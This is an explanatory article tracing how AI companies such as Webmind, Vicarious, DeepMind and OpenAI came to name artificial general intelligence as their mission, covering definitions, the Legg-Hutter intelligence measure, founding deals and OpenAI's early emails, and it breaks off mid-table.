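# How AI companies came to name artificial general intelligence as their mission

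## What it means for a company to have AGI as its mission

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. In 2010 a few researchers and some very small firms were trying to build it. By 2026 several of the world's largest AI developers named AGI, or something beyond it, as their mission. The companies that say they are racing toward it are together worth more than $1 trillion, according to *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has the best-known mission, which is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". DeepMind, a London start-up founded in 2010 and now owned by Google, set out to "solve intelligence". Meta, the owner of Facebook, joined them in January 2024, as Axios reported in *Meta's "general intelligence" quest*. These companies differ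 a good deal in what they mean by AGI and in what, if anything, the mission obliges them to do.

### AGI and superintelligence

Most definitions of AGI compare a machine with a person. In its briefing *AGI*, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives the common definition as a system that would match or exceed human abilities across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. A strong chess program does not qualify because it is not general. It cannot draft a contract or work out why a patient has a fever. Writers disagree about which person to compare the machine with. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the median human, while *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult. For its own purposes, METR requires expert-level work, including complex projects that last months. OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, instead defines AGI by whether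 systems outperform people at most economically valuable work.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. Like AGI, superintelligence has to be broad, so *From AGI to ASI* excludes AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go but was superhuman at nothing else. The border between AGI and superintelligence is unclear, because today's models already beat people at many tasks and the first AGI would therefore be superhuman at some things from the start. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 bill by two members of the US Congress, Sanders and Casar, counts as "superintelligence"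 any system that merely matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, which most researchers would call AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to turn their definition into a measurement. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists derived from about a century of test results, and weighted each at 10%. They then tested AI models on the kinds of problems psychologists give people. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%. GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. The score leaves out physical skill and specialised job knowledge, so it does not predict how much of the economy a model could take over. Google DeepMind's researchers proposed a similar scheme with ten faculties in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). According to Kahn,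 a model would have to reach at least the human median in all ten to count as AGI.

Companies have mostly been vaguer than this. When a reporter asked Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, what he meant by general intelligence, he said he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition". *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that many definitions come from the AI companies themselves, and that each company's version tends to get mixed up with whatever its own best model can do. A company with AGI as its mission can therefore argue about, and sometimes decide, when it has achieved that mission.

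### Mission, legal purpose, research goal and forecast

Someone who says that a company "is going for AGI" may be talking about its publicity, its legal constitution, its research or its chief executive's opinion about the future. These differ more often than one might expect.

A stated mission is the purpose a company officially and publicly gives for its existence, usually on its website, in a founding announcement or in a charter. A company can easily write or change this statement, although employees and journalists may hold the company to it. An executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence of the company's mission, because the executive can make it without anyone else at the company agreeing.

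The legal purpose of a company or charity is the one stated in its founding documents, which courts or regulators may enforce. For an ordinary American company, this purpose is often as broad as "any lawful business", in which case a mission on the website adds nothing to the directors' duties. When the founding documents name a specific purpose, the exact wording matters, because a duty to build AGI differs from a duty to see that AGI benefits people, whoever builds it.

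A research goal is what a company's scientists are organised and paid to achieve, whether or not the stated mission names it. The evidence for it is who the company hires, how teams divide their work and which projects get computing power. A firm might name AGI as its mission while nearly all of its engineers work on ranking advertisements. It might also organise all its work around general intelligence while advertising itself as a robotics supplier. A whole field can have a research goal too, and *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) objects to AGI as the goal of the field.

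A forecast is a claim about when AGI will come, or that it has come already. Anyone can make one, and making one does not show an intention to build AGI. In the same week that Zuckerberg announced Meta's goal of building AGI, the company's top AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was forecasting that it was far off. He told an audience in Davos that the field was "nowhere near human level intelligence" and that he would be happy to see a machine as smart as a cat by the end of his career. Forecasts also depend heavily on how AGI is defined, so two that are twenty years apart may not disagree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) found forecasters using several definitions. Some ask when machines could carry out most professions as well as a typical person, and others ask when AI will have a large measurable effect on the whole economy.

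Four questions sort these matters out for any given company:

1. Does an official text name AGI, or describe it in other words?
2. Does the law bind the company to it?
3. Does the company organise its research around it?
4. Has the company accepted a cost for it?

What a company has sacrificed for its goal is the hardest question to answer and probably the most informative. The company may have turned down revenue, given up some control, delayed a product or lost an investor. Heavy spending on computers is ambiguous evidence, because the same machines that might lead to AGI also run products that customers pay for. None of the questions is about forecasts, because a prediction may explain why a company chose its goal but cannot show that the company has one.

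### A company that announces AGI, and one that avoids the word

Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has twice said that AGI has been achieved. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI might start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion, which was Fridman's proposed test for AGI. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang answered, adding that the business would not have to stay that valuable. Later in the conversation he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building another Nvidia at zero. In September he declared AGI again on the social network X, citing GPT-6 Astra, a new OpenAI model that he said had been trained on 100,000 Nvidia chips. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, noted that Huang did not mention the billion-dollar test this time.

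None of this answers any of the four questions in Nvidia's favour. A podcast and a social media post are not official statements of purpose, and they create no legal duty. The research that Huang praised was OpenAI's. As for cost, the declaration was closer to an advertisement. The AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to make it, and TechSpot (2026) wrote that he sounded like a man trying to sell more chips. Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion, up 106% in a year. Nvidia does more for AGI than most of the companies that profess it, since many of them train their models on its hardware, but supplying that hardware does not make AGI Nvidia's own mission.

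Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, is hard to classify because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. He means AI that exceeds top experts in most fields and can work on its own, which is a higher bar than the median-human definition of AGI. A search for the letters AGI would miss this, so the test has to be the capability a text describes. In 2026 Amodei said he suspected that AI able to do most or all jobs would arrive in much less than five years, but that forecast doesn't establish the company's purpose. His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, uses the term AGI more readily. *Pathways to AGI* reports her speculation that some current models have already reached a kind of AGI, because Claude's coding is comparable to that of the company's top engineers.

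Whether a company says "AGI" or "powerful AI" makes no difference to the other three questions. A court would interpret a purpose clause by what it requires, whichever term it contained. Researchers making one model better at everything are doing the same work under either name, and a sacrifice made for that goal is just as large.

### Firms that aimed at general intelligence before the large laboratories

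Around 2010 most people who worked on AI, in universities and in industry, built systems for a single task, such as recognising speech, sorting documents or playing a particular game. A program that had learned one of these tasks could not take up another. IBM's Watson, which won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, became the famous example of such a system. ZDNet's *The ghost in the machine* illustrated the limits with Siri, Apple's voice assistant, whose developers would more or less have had to start again to make it play *Jeopardy!* as well. The computer scientist Ben Goertzel had already complained in a 2001 essay, *Webmind*, that the field dealt almost entirely with "highly specialized problems constituting small aspects of intelligence".

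Goertzel ran a company that aimed to build AGI before DeepMind existed, although Kahn calls DeepMind the first company to make AGI a business goal. Goertzel's company, Webmind Inc. of New York, set out to create and sell "the world's first truly intelligent computer program", an aim he called "real AI". He told its story in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001), which he wrote a week after it closed. The family of one of the six founders provided seed money in early 1998, enough for a few months. A column in the *Wall Street Journal* then brought in cash from wealthy readers, a small Chicago venture capital firm invested in 1999, and a retired banker, Andy Siciliano, joined as chief executive with a substantial investment. One partner at the Chicago firm sold the shares to others as a "cocktail party investment" that would leave buyers either very rich or with a good story about a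 swindle.

At its peak Webmind had 130 staff, 60 of them in Brazil. They designed the AI Engine as a large collection of small software agents, each specialising in an area such as reasoning or language. The agents would find patterns in one another's activity and build new agents from those patterns. In the notice of its likely bankruptcy, Webmind predicted that the engine would show "true human-level intelligence" by mid-2002. Meanwhile the company tried to support itself by selling simpler products that used parts of the technology, including one program that predicted financial markets from the news and another that sorted documents into categories. Few customers bought them. The first complete version of the engine, at the start of 2001, was hundreds of times too slow for anyone to begin teaching it. An overseas media company then withdrew from a multimillion-dollar investment after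 eight months of negotiation, and Webmind closed on 2 April 2001.

Goertzel blamed Webmind's failure on bad luck, weak marketing and the lack of a spin-off product that people wanted. He denied that slow progress on real AI had to be fatal, and pointed to Cycorp, whose project had begun in 1984 with a similar aim and was still going. He was not a neutral witness, but by his own account the engine used up money every month and brought in no revenue, and he concluded that such a project needed about five years of funding at the outset. Webmind scores higher on the question of cost than most of its successors.

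Adaptive AI, which the entrepreneur Peter Voss founded in December 2001, faced the same problem and survived, but it set its original goal aside. Voss wanted a commercially viable general-purpose AI engine, and his company finished a first version in 2008 and began selling it. According to Futurism's *AGI Innovations secures $4 Million in Funding to develop AGI*, Voss found that the commercial work validated his approach but shifted all attention to solutions for particular customers. "Our AGI research was essentially halted," he said. In 2014 he formed another company, AGI Innovations, to resume that research, with $4 million and a plan for 30 months of work. Goertzel also tried again, building a successor engine at a firm called Novamente with Cassio Pennachin, who had led much of the engineering at Webmind. The publisher's notice for their 2007 book, *Artificial General Intelligence*,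 describes the work of Goertzel's firms as the development and commercialisation of AGI technology, so the term was in business use three years before DeepMind was founded.

Vicarious had far more money. Dileep George, an engineer who studied the brain, and Scott Phoenix, an entrepreneur, founded it in California in 2010, the same year as DeepMind. According to Freethink's *Meet the startup developing human-level artificial intelligence*, Phoenix reasoned that human-level AI could help cure cancer or invent fusion power in hours or days, which would make it the last technology anyone needed to build. The company raised $15 million in 2012 and $40 million in 2014, and it eventually advertised more than $250 million in funding on its website. Zuckerberg and Elon Musk both invested, years before either announced an AGI effort of his own.

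On the same website, Vicarious called AGI "the finish line" and set out the stages for reaching it: industrial applications, AI for robots, general-purpose robots and, finally, human-level AI. It compared these with SpaceX's progression from satellite logistics to a reusable rocket to a colony on Mars. Vicarious got as far as robots for companies such as Pitney Bowes, an American mailing and logistics business. In 2022 Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought Vicarious, merged its robotics business with Intrinsic, another Alphabet company, and moved the research team, including George, to DeepMind to work on AGI.

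## Solving intelligence: DeepMind and Google

When the Vicarious researchers moved to DeepMind in 2022, they joined a laboratory that had pursued the same goal since 2010, for most of that time with Google's money. DeepMind's slogan was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Taken literally, this means that intelligence is a single problem with a general solution, and that whoever finds the solution can apply it to other problems, from curing diseases to generating energy.

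### Intelligence as one problem

Neither belief is obvious. Psychologists have long argued about whether human intelligence is one ability or several. Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which he attributed to a general factor, *g*. Howard Gardner proposed seven separate intelligences, including a musical one and a bodily one. If machine intelligence were divided in the same way, a company that solved one kind would still have to solve the other six.

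Shane Legg, later one of DeepMind's three founders, had taken the side of generality in his academic work. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and boiled them down to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent can be a person, a dog or a program. They then turned the phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

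- π (pi) is the agent, which means any rule for choosing the next action from the history of what the agent has seen, done and earned.
- μ (mu) is an environment. It responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. Because the environment hands out the rewards, it also sets the goal.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out more than 1 in total.
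- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with a question from an intelligence test: what follows 2, 4, 6, 8? Nearly everyone answers 10, although a more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58. The measure has to give simple environments more weight than complex ones to reward agents for guessing as sensible people do.

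Suppose, as a toy example, that only two environments existed. In Switch, the agent earns a reward whenever it presses a different button from last time, and the shortest program for this environment takes 2 bits. In Chess, the agent earns a reward for winning, and the shortest program takes 10 bits. These numbers are invented, and real programs would be much longer. A chess computer wins every game of chess but never learns to alternate buttons in Switch. A simple learner learns to alternate buttons after some mistakes but plays chess very badly.

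| Agent | Reward in Switch (weight 1/4) | Reward in Chess (weight 1/1,024) | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess computer | 0 | 1 | about 0.001 |
| Simple learner | 0.6 | 0 | 0.15 |

The learner scores about 150 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, below a very basic learning program, because Deep Blue could not exploit even trivial patterns outside chess.

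However, the ranking depends on the language used to write the shortest program. In a language with a built-in command for chess, Chess might take 2 bits and Switch 10. The chess computer would then score 0.25 and the learner about 0.0006. Legg and Hutter concede that changing the language can reorder agents and that nobody has found an elegant remedy, but they expect the effect to be minor for very capable machines as long as the language is simple. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects more fundamentally to using Occam's razor to justify the definition.

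This formula gives "solving intelligence" a fairly exact meaning, which is finding the agent with the highest possible score. In theory, Hutter had already found that agent, AIXI. It considers every environment it might be in, weighted by its experience so far and a preference for simple ones, and takes the action with the greatest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K in general, and the rest of the calculation would take far too long anyway. The practical problem, which Legg and Hutter called a key goal of AI, is to get as much intelligence as possible from each unit of computation.

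The "no free lunch" theorem rules out a general solution when every possible problem counts equally. In that case no method beats any other on average, because what a method gains on some problems it loses on the rest. Legg and Hutter reply that their problems do not count equally, so the theorem does not apply to their formula. But a general solution is useful in practice only if the real world is also full of patterns that a machine can learn. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, thinks it is. In the interview *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he argued that most things in nature, from the behaviour of a cell to the orbit of a planet, have a stable structure that has survived over time, and that a neural network could probably learn it. Hassabis has also said he expects AGI to master macroeconomics and financial systems, but his argument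 is less convincing there than for cells, because markets change when people learn to predict them.

The measure leaves out several things that people usually want from a definition of intelligence. Consciousness and understanding count only if they improve performance, and the amount of computing power an agent uses does not affect its score. No point on the scale marks human level. Legg and Hutter wondered whether a person would score especially well, since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. They also took goals as given. An agent with a very high score would be good at getting rewards, whatever the rewards were for, so the score does not measure whether the agent would benefit the world.

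### The founding of DeepMind

Hassabis came to AGI through games. He was a chess prodigy in north London, designed video games as a teenager and later ran his own studio, Elixir, which he closed in 2005. He then took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London, where he met Legg. The third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, was a friend from his youth. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a biography of Hassabis, is the main account of the company. Mallaby interviewed him for more than thirty hours and also drew on his detractors. *DeepMind and Google* (Hodson, 2019), an article in The Economist's magazine *1843*, covers the first eight years. Hassabis declined to speak to Hodson, who relied on 25 other sources, most of them anonymous.

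Hodson opens with a talk that Hassabis gave on 14 August 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a San Francisco conference about machines overtaking people. Hassabis told the audience that he would discuss approaches to building something, stalled, and then said "AGI", as though he had only just realised how ambitious this sounded. But he had already been open about the ambition. AGI was in the title of the talk, and two days earlier he had explained his plan for it in an interview for The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010). Legg spoke at the same conference on universal measures of intelligence, according to *Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up*.

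In the talk, Hassabis rejected two established routes to AGI. Researchers in symbolic AI had tried to write down all the rules of thought, but he considered them too subtle to write down. Others wanted to copy the brain's physical networks, which he compared to studying Microsoft Excel by examining a computer's transistors. He told the Kurzweil Library that AGI was at least 50 years away by that method. He proposed finding out which algorithms the brain uses and running them on silicon, in whatever form suited a computer. He thought the hardest gap to close was between perception and abstract knowledge. A program could be taught to recognise an image, but nobody had a good way for it to learn from images what a city is.

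His opening slide carried the name DeepMind, which nobody had used in public before. The company's first accounts run from 23 September 2010, when it was still a shell called Friars 2022 Limited, and Hodson dates its official founding to 15 November. Hassabis had also sketched out how the company might fund its research by designing games. Webmind and Adaptive AI had both struggled with similar arrangements. DeepMind avoided the problem by finding people who would fund the research directly.

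### Why Peter Thiel invested, and why he stopped

The most important of these people was Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the Singularity Summit. Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and Hodson describes the lecture as a pretext for getting a minute of Thiel's time. The approach worked, and DeepMind raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel.

Thiel had explained at the previous year's summit why he cared about such projects. He worried less about a robot uprising than about the breakthrough taking too long, because he thought the world needed new technology to hold off economic decline. He also liked to back ideas that other investors dismissed, and in 2010 AGI was one of them. The LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography cites this as part of the reason he was comfortable investing.

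By late 2012 Thiel refused to put in more money, saying DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds the second complaint bizarre, given how few people took AGI seriously in 2012, but it makes more sense from an investor who wants to buy before anyone else does. Other backers who had invested by then or soon would included Elon Musk and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who says in *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that he missed the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1%. According to Hodson, Thiel and the other early investors made a 5,000% return when Google bought the company.

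### When the slogan appeared

Hodson writes that DeepMind's mission statement was the same in 2010 as in 2019: to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Others assume this too. In an interview published by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Jonathan Levin reminded Hassabis that he had started DeepMind with a vision of solving intelligence and then everything else.

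The contemporary record is different. In the Kurzweil Library interview of August 2010, Hassabis discussed AGI and the brain's algorithms but did not use the slogan. Legg's *From academia to industry* (2014) described the founders' vision as combining machine learning with neuroscience "to create artificial agents with general intelligence". IBTimes UK (2015) reported the full slogan from a talk Hassabis gave at a Google event, where he also compared the company to the Apollo programme. EA Forum's *DeepMind* cites a later source for the mission, Clemency Burton-Hill's February 2016 profile of Hassabis in the *Observer*.

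DeepMind was certainly using the slogan by 2015 and may well have used it earlier, for example in a pitch to investors. The aim itself is securely dated to 2010, when Hassabis stated it more plainly than the slogan does. "AGI" names a kind of machine that people could at least roughly recognise, whereas "intelligence" could cover much of neuroscience and almost any AI product.

### The sale to Google

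Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $600 million. Hodson writes that the company had plenty of cash and did not need to sell. But Mallaby's reviewer, following Mallaby, writes that funding constraints had gradually become uncomfortable and that Hassabis disliked spending his time on fundraising. These accounts could both be true if DeepMind had money in the bank but expensive research ahead of it.

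Facebook offered more for DeepMind than Google did, but Hassabis turned it down. After talking to Mark Zuckerberg, he had concluded that Zuckerberg did not see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk also tried to buy DeepMind. Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. His rejection of Facebook's offer is among the best evidence that he took AGI seriously as a goal, because it cost him and his investors money.

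The founders also asked for conditions. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers had drafted. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist, so that Google could not simply take it. Another source told him that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement, and Google did not publish the board members' names.

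If Hodson's source was right, this was a serious legal commitment, and an unusual one for a company the size of Google. But the contract covered only who would control AGI. It did not oblige Google to build AGI or to share the benefits. It would matter most once someone decided that a particular system counted as core AGI technology, and Google and DeepMind had good reason to disagree about when that had happened.

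Beyond a board, Hassabis hoped that the best researchers in the field would work as one team on safe superintelligence, sometimes with the Manhattan Project as the model. According to the *Book review*, this went wrong after Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a DeepMind safety board meeting at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and heard DeepMind's plans. They then backed OpenAI as a rival, and Hassabis felt that they had double-crossed him.

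In public, DeepMind's founders presented the sale as a good fit. Google's mission was to "organize the world's information", and Hassabis described AGI in 2015 as a process that automatically turns unstructured information into useful knowledge. According to Business Insider's *Google* (2015), Suleyman told a conference that year that DeepMind's work would improve Google's existing services. DeepMind could evidently present its AGI research as a way to improve search and video recommendations when Google needed that justification.

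### Research on Google's money

DeepMind's early research followed the slogan fairly closely. Its program DQN learned to play 49 Atari video games from the screen pixels and an instruction to maximise the score. This is close to a small working version of Legg and Hutter's framework, with one agent, many environments and a reward. In *Breakout*, where the player uses a bat and ball to knock out a wall of bricks, the program learned by itself to send the ball behind the wall.

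Hodson also described weaknesses in DeepMind's approach. The *Breakout* player would have failed if someone had moved the bat slightly higher on the screen, until it had trained thousands more times. Defining the reward was a bigger difficulty. A game has a score, but hospitals and power grids rarely have a single number that measures how well they are running, and people disagree about what that number should be. Legg and Hutter's definition did not address this problem because they had assumed that every environment provides a reward. Several current and former researchers at DeepMind and Google told Hodson that they doubted the company could reach AGI by mastering simulated environments.

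DeepMind produced its most celebrated scientific work, AlphaFold, without general intelligence. AlphaFold is a specialised system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It supports Hassabis's belief that nature is full of learnable patterns, but the slogan had put intelligence first and everything else afterwards. When Levin asked him in 2026 how the plan had gone, Hassabis said its broad arcs had gone "unbelievably well, perhaps".

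DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017. It spent £200 million on staff and charged other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services. Google covered the loss, which it could easily afford, and got publicity and talented researchers in return. The loss is therefore weaker evidence of a commitment to AGI than it would be at a small firm.

### Project Mario

The founders wanted more protection than the 2014 agreement had given them, and events at DeepMind's health division may help explain why. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patients' data would never be linked with Google accounts or products, and he had set up an independent review panel. One member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was more window-dressing than real oversight. Its chairman, Julian Huppert, disagreed, pointing out that members could speak openly. In November 2018 Google folded the division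 into its own health business, and the partner hospitals got three days' notice. DeepMind said no contracts would move without its partners' consent.

The panel had no power to stop the transfer. The founders wanted something stronger for DeepMind as a whole, and their campaign, known as Project Mario, lasted for years. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that the founders had sought the kind of legal structure that non-profit groups use, arguing that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google turned them down, and DeepMind's leaders told their staff that the talks were over.

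It is hard to see how the founders could have won. Hodson had identified two sources of Hassabis's influence over Google, the loyalty of his researchers and the good publicity that DeepMind generated. These gave Google a reason to treat him well, but they did not entitle him to leave, and Google owned all of DeepMind's shares and covered its losses. The campaign also casts some doubt on the Review Agreement, because the founders would have had less reason to spend years looking for another arrangement if the Ethics Board had really secured control of AGI.

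In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's success, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and made Hassabis head of the combined unit. Around that time, Hassabis told Mallaby that it was "wartime" and that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn. Whatever independence DeepMind had kept until then, it was now responsible for Google's most important product.

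### From "solve intelligence" to "build AI responsibly"

By the early 2020s, DeepMind was describing its work as solving intelligence "to advance science and benefit humanity", which replaced the vague "everything else" in its earlier mission. Google DeepMind's current mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity".

The later wording is safer for the company. A laboratory that sets out to solve intelligence can fail or finish, but one that sets out to build AI responsibly meets its goal whenever it builds AI with reasonable care. The word "responsibly" adds a promise about conduct, but the statement has no test of that promise and no outside body to apply one. The new goal is also more common, since any company with a chatbot builds AI, whereas very few claim to be solving intelligence.

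Google DeepMind still names AGI as a goal in its official texts, though its mission statement no longer requires it to achieve AGI. On its website, the company predicts that AI, and eventually AGI, could bring about one of history's biggest changes, and it describes building general AI systems as DeepMind's original purpose. Its researchers also published the 2026 scheme for measuring progress toward AGI.

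### Google's leaders take up AGI

Google's founders were sympathetic from early on. Larry Page, whose father had studied neural networks in the 1960s, once said that he built Google solely to found an AI company. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, was slower. Mallaby's account of his dealings with Hassabis around 2017 gave the reviewer the impression that Pichai was somewhat short-sighted about AI. In a March 2023 interview on the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork*, Pichai said that AI systems would be so capable that it almost didn't matter whether they counted as AGI. On Lex Fridman's podcast in June 2025, he guessed that AGI would arrive a little after 2030. He preferred to call the current stage "artificial jagged intelligence", since models were brilliant at some things and poor at others. Pichai was comfortable talking about AGI by then, but he didn't describe it as Google's purpose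 in either interview.

Sergey Brin, Google's other founder, treated AGI as a goal. In February 2025 he wrote to the staff working on Gemini, Google's main family of models, that "the final race to A.G.I. is afoot" and that Google could win it if they worked harder. He recommended about 60 hours a week. The *New York Times* published the memo's contents. That May he joined Hassabis on stage at Google's annual developer conference and said that Google fully intended Gemini to be the first AGI. Brin had no executive title at the time, although he and Page still held a majority of the votes at Alphabet. Google's mission statement was still about organising the world's information.

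## AGI that benefits humanity: OpenAI's changing statements

OpenAI, which Musk and Hoffman backed as a rival to DeepMind, is probably the company people most associate with AGI. Its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but its founding announcement of December 2015 did not use the term AGI. The founders had privately discussed building general AI, and OpenAI was using the term publicly by about late 2017. The mission line of its tax returns did not include it until the return for 2024.

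### The 2015 announcement

In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit research company. Its goal was to "advance digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, without needing to make a financial return. Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, the research director, signed the announcement with the rest of the team. Musk and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, were co-chairs. Donors had committed $1 billion, although OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it over the next few years. Musk and Thiel, both early backers of DeepMind, were among the donors to this new competitor.

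Brockman and Sutskever described AGI without naming it. They wrote that AI systems would in the extreme case "reach human performance on virtually every intellectual task", and they twice referred to "human-level AI". But they did not commit OpenAI to building it. They wrote that nobody could predict when human-level AI would come within reach, and that when it did, it would be important to have a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. They hoped OpenAI would become that institution. A reader in 2015 could reasonably have taken OpenAI for a well-funded public laboratory that would publish its papers, share its patents and be on hand when somebody achieved human-level AI.

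At some point after its launch, OpenAI removed the word "safely" from the announcement on its website but left the original date at the top of the page. On the current page, the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the press release for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. In that copy, the phrase ends "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words from OpenAI's website the day after the launch.

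The edit removes safety as a limit on how widely AI should be spread, leaving only practicality. It would be a mistake to conclude much from this, though, because OpenAI used almost the same phrase without "safely" in its tax return for 2016, in a sentence that also mentions building safe AI. The shorter wording may therefore be nearly as old as the organisation.

### What the founders wrote to each other

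Musk later sued OpenAI, and the case made many of the founders' emails public. OpenAI published others itself. In the earliest important one, dated 25 May 2015, Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought the answer was almost definitely no. In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a Manhattan Project for AI.

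In an email to Musk a month later, Altman gave the planned laboratory the mission of creating "the first general AI" and using it to empower individuals. The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk* presents this email as a glimpse of OpenAI's origins. Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". When it was unclear what that required, five people would decide, and he suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

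OpenAI's private mission was bolder than the one it announced. Altman wanted to build general AI, and to build it first, but the announcement mentions neither aim and leaves out Google. Some of the difference was presentation. In November Brockman told Musk he hoped OpenAI would enter the field "as a neutral group" and turn the conversation toward humanity winning, rather than any one company. Musk, who was rewriting the opening paragraphs three days before the launch, thought the whole point of the announcement was to attract the best researchers. He had also insisted on a funding figure of $1 billion instead of $100 million to avoid "sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. His draft already contained the phrase "digital intelligence". Nobody added "AGI", perhaps because many researchers in 2015 thought the idea was fanciful, but the founders did not discuss the word in their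 emails about the draft.

OpenAI's founders were certainly thinking about DeepMind. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was preparing "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's recruits, and OpenAI promptly raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Musk was describing a rival, though, and DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a structure that would keep AGI out of any single company's control.

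The emails also show that the founders qualified the "open" in OpenAI early. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI announced that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish, Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. Everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, he wrote, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He considered sharing everything the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

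The abbreviation AGI first appears in these emails in June 2017. The following month Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a message headed "The business of building AGI". He wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible and from 55 staff to 200 by January 2020, and he believed that AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. His forecasts were not reliable, since he also expected AI to have solved robotics completely within three years. But the message is very strong evidence that AGI was a research goal, because he was planning OpenAI's hiring and computing budget around it.

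In September 2017, during a dispute over who would control a proposed for-profit company, Sutskever and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". The founders' second aim, avoiding a dictatorship, could conflict with being first. Sutskever and Brockman feared that Hassabis could create one, and they told Musk that the control he was demanding would let him become a dictator too. In the same email they asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

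### From building AGI to ensuring its benefits

On an undated copy of its About page, OpenAI gave its mission as "to build safe AGI" and to spread the benefits as widely and evenly as possible. The page lists 60 full-time researchers and engineers, slightly more than the 55 staff in Sutskever's message of July 2017, which suggests the copy dates from late that year.

The better-known text is the Charter of April 2018. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) treated it as a change of direction and described OpenAI as "all-in on AGI", but OpenAI had made that commitment some months earlier. The article also gave the mission as developing AGI, which was closer to the wording on the older About page. Under the Charter, OpenAI's mission is instead to "ensure" that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI will try to build safe and beneficial AGI directly,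 but will also "consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others" in doing so.

The two versions give different verdicts on the same events:

| What happens | Mission of about 2017: build safe AGI and spread its benefits | Mission of 2018: ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |
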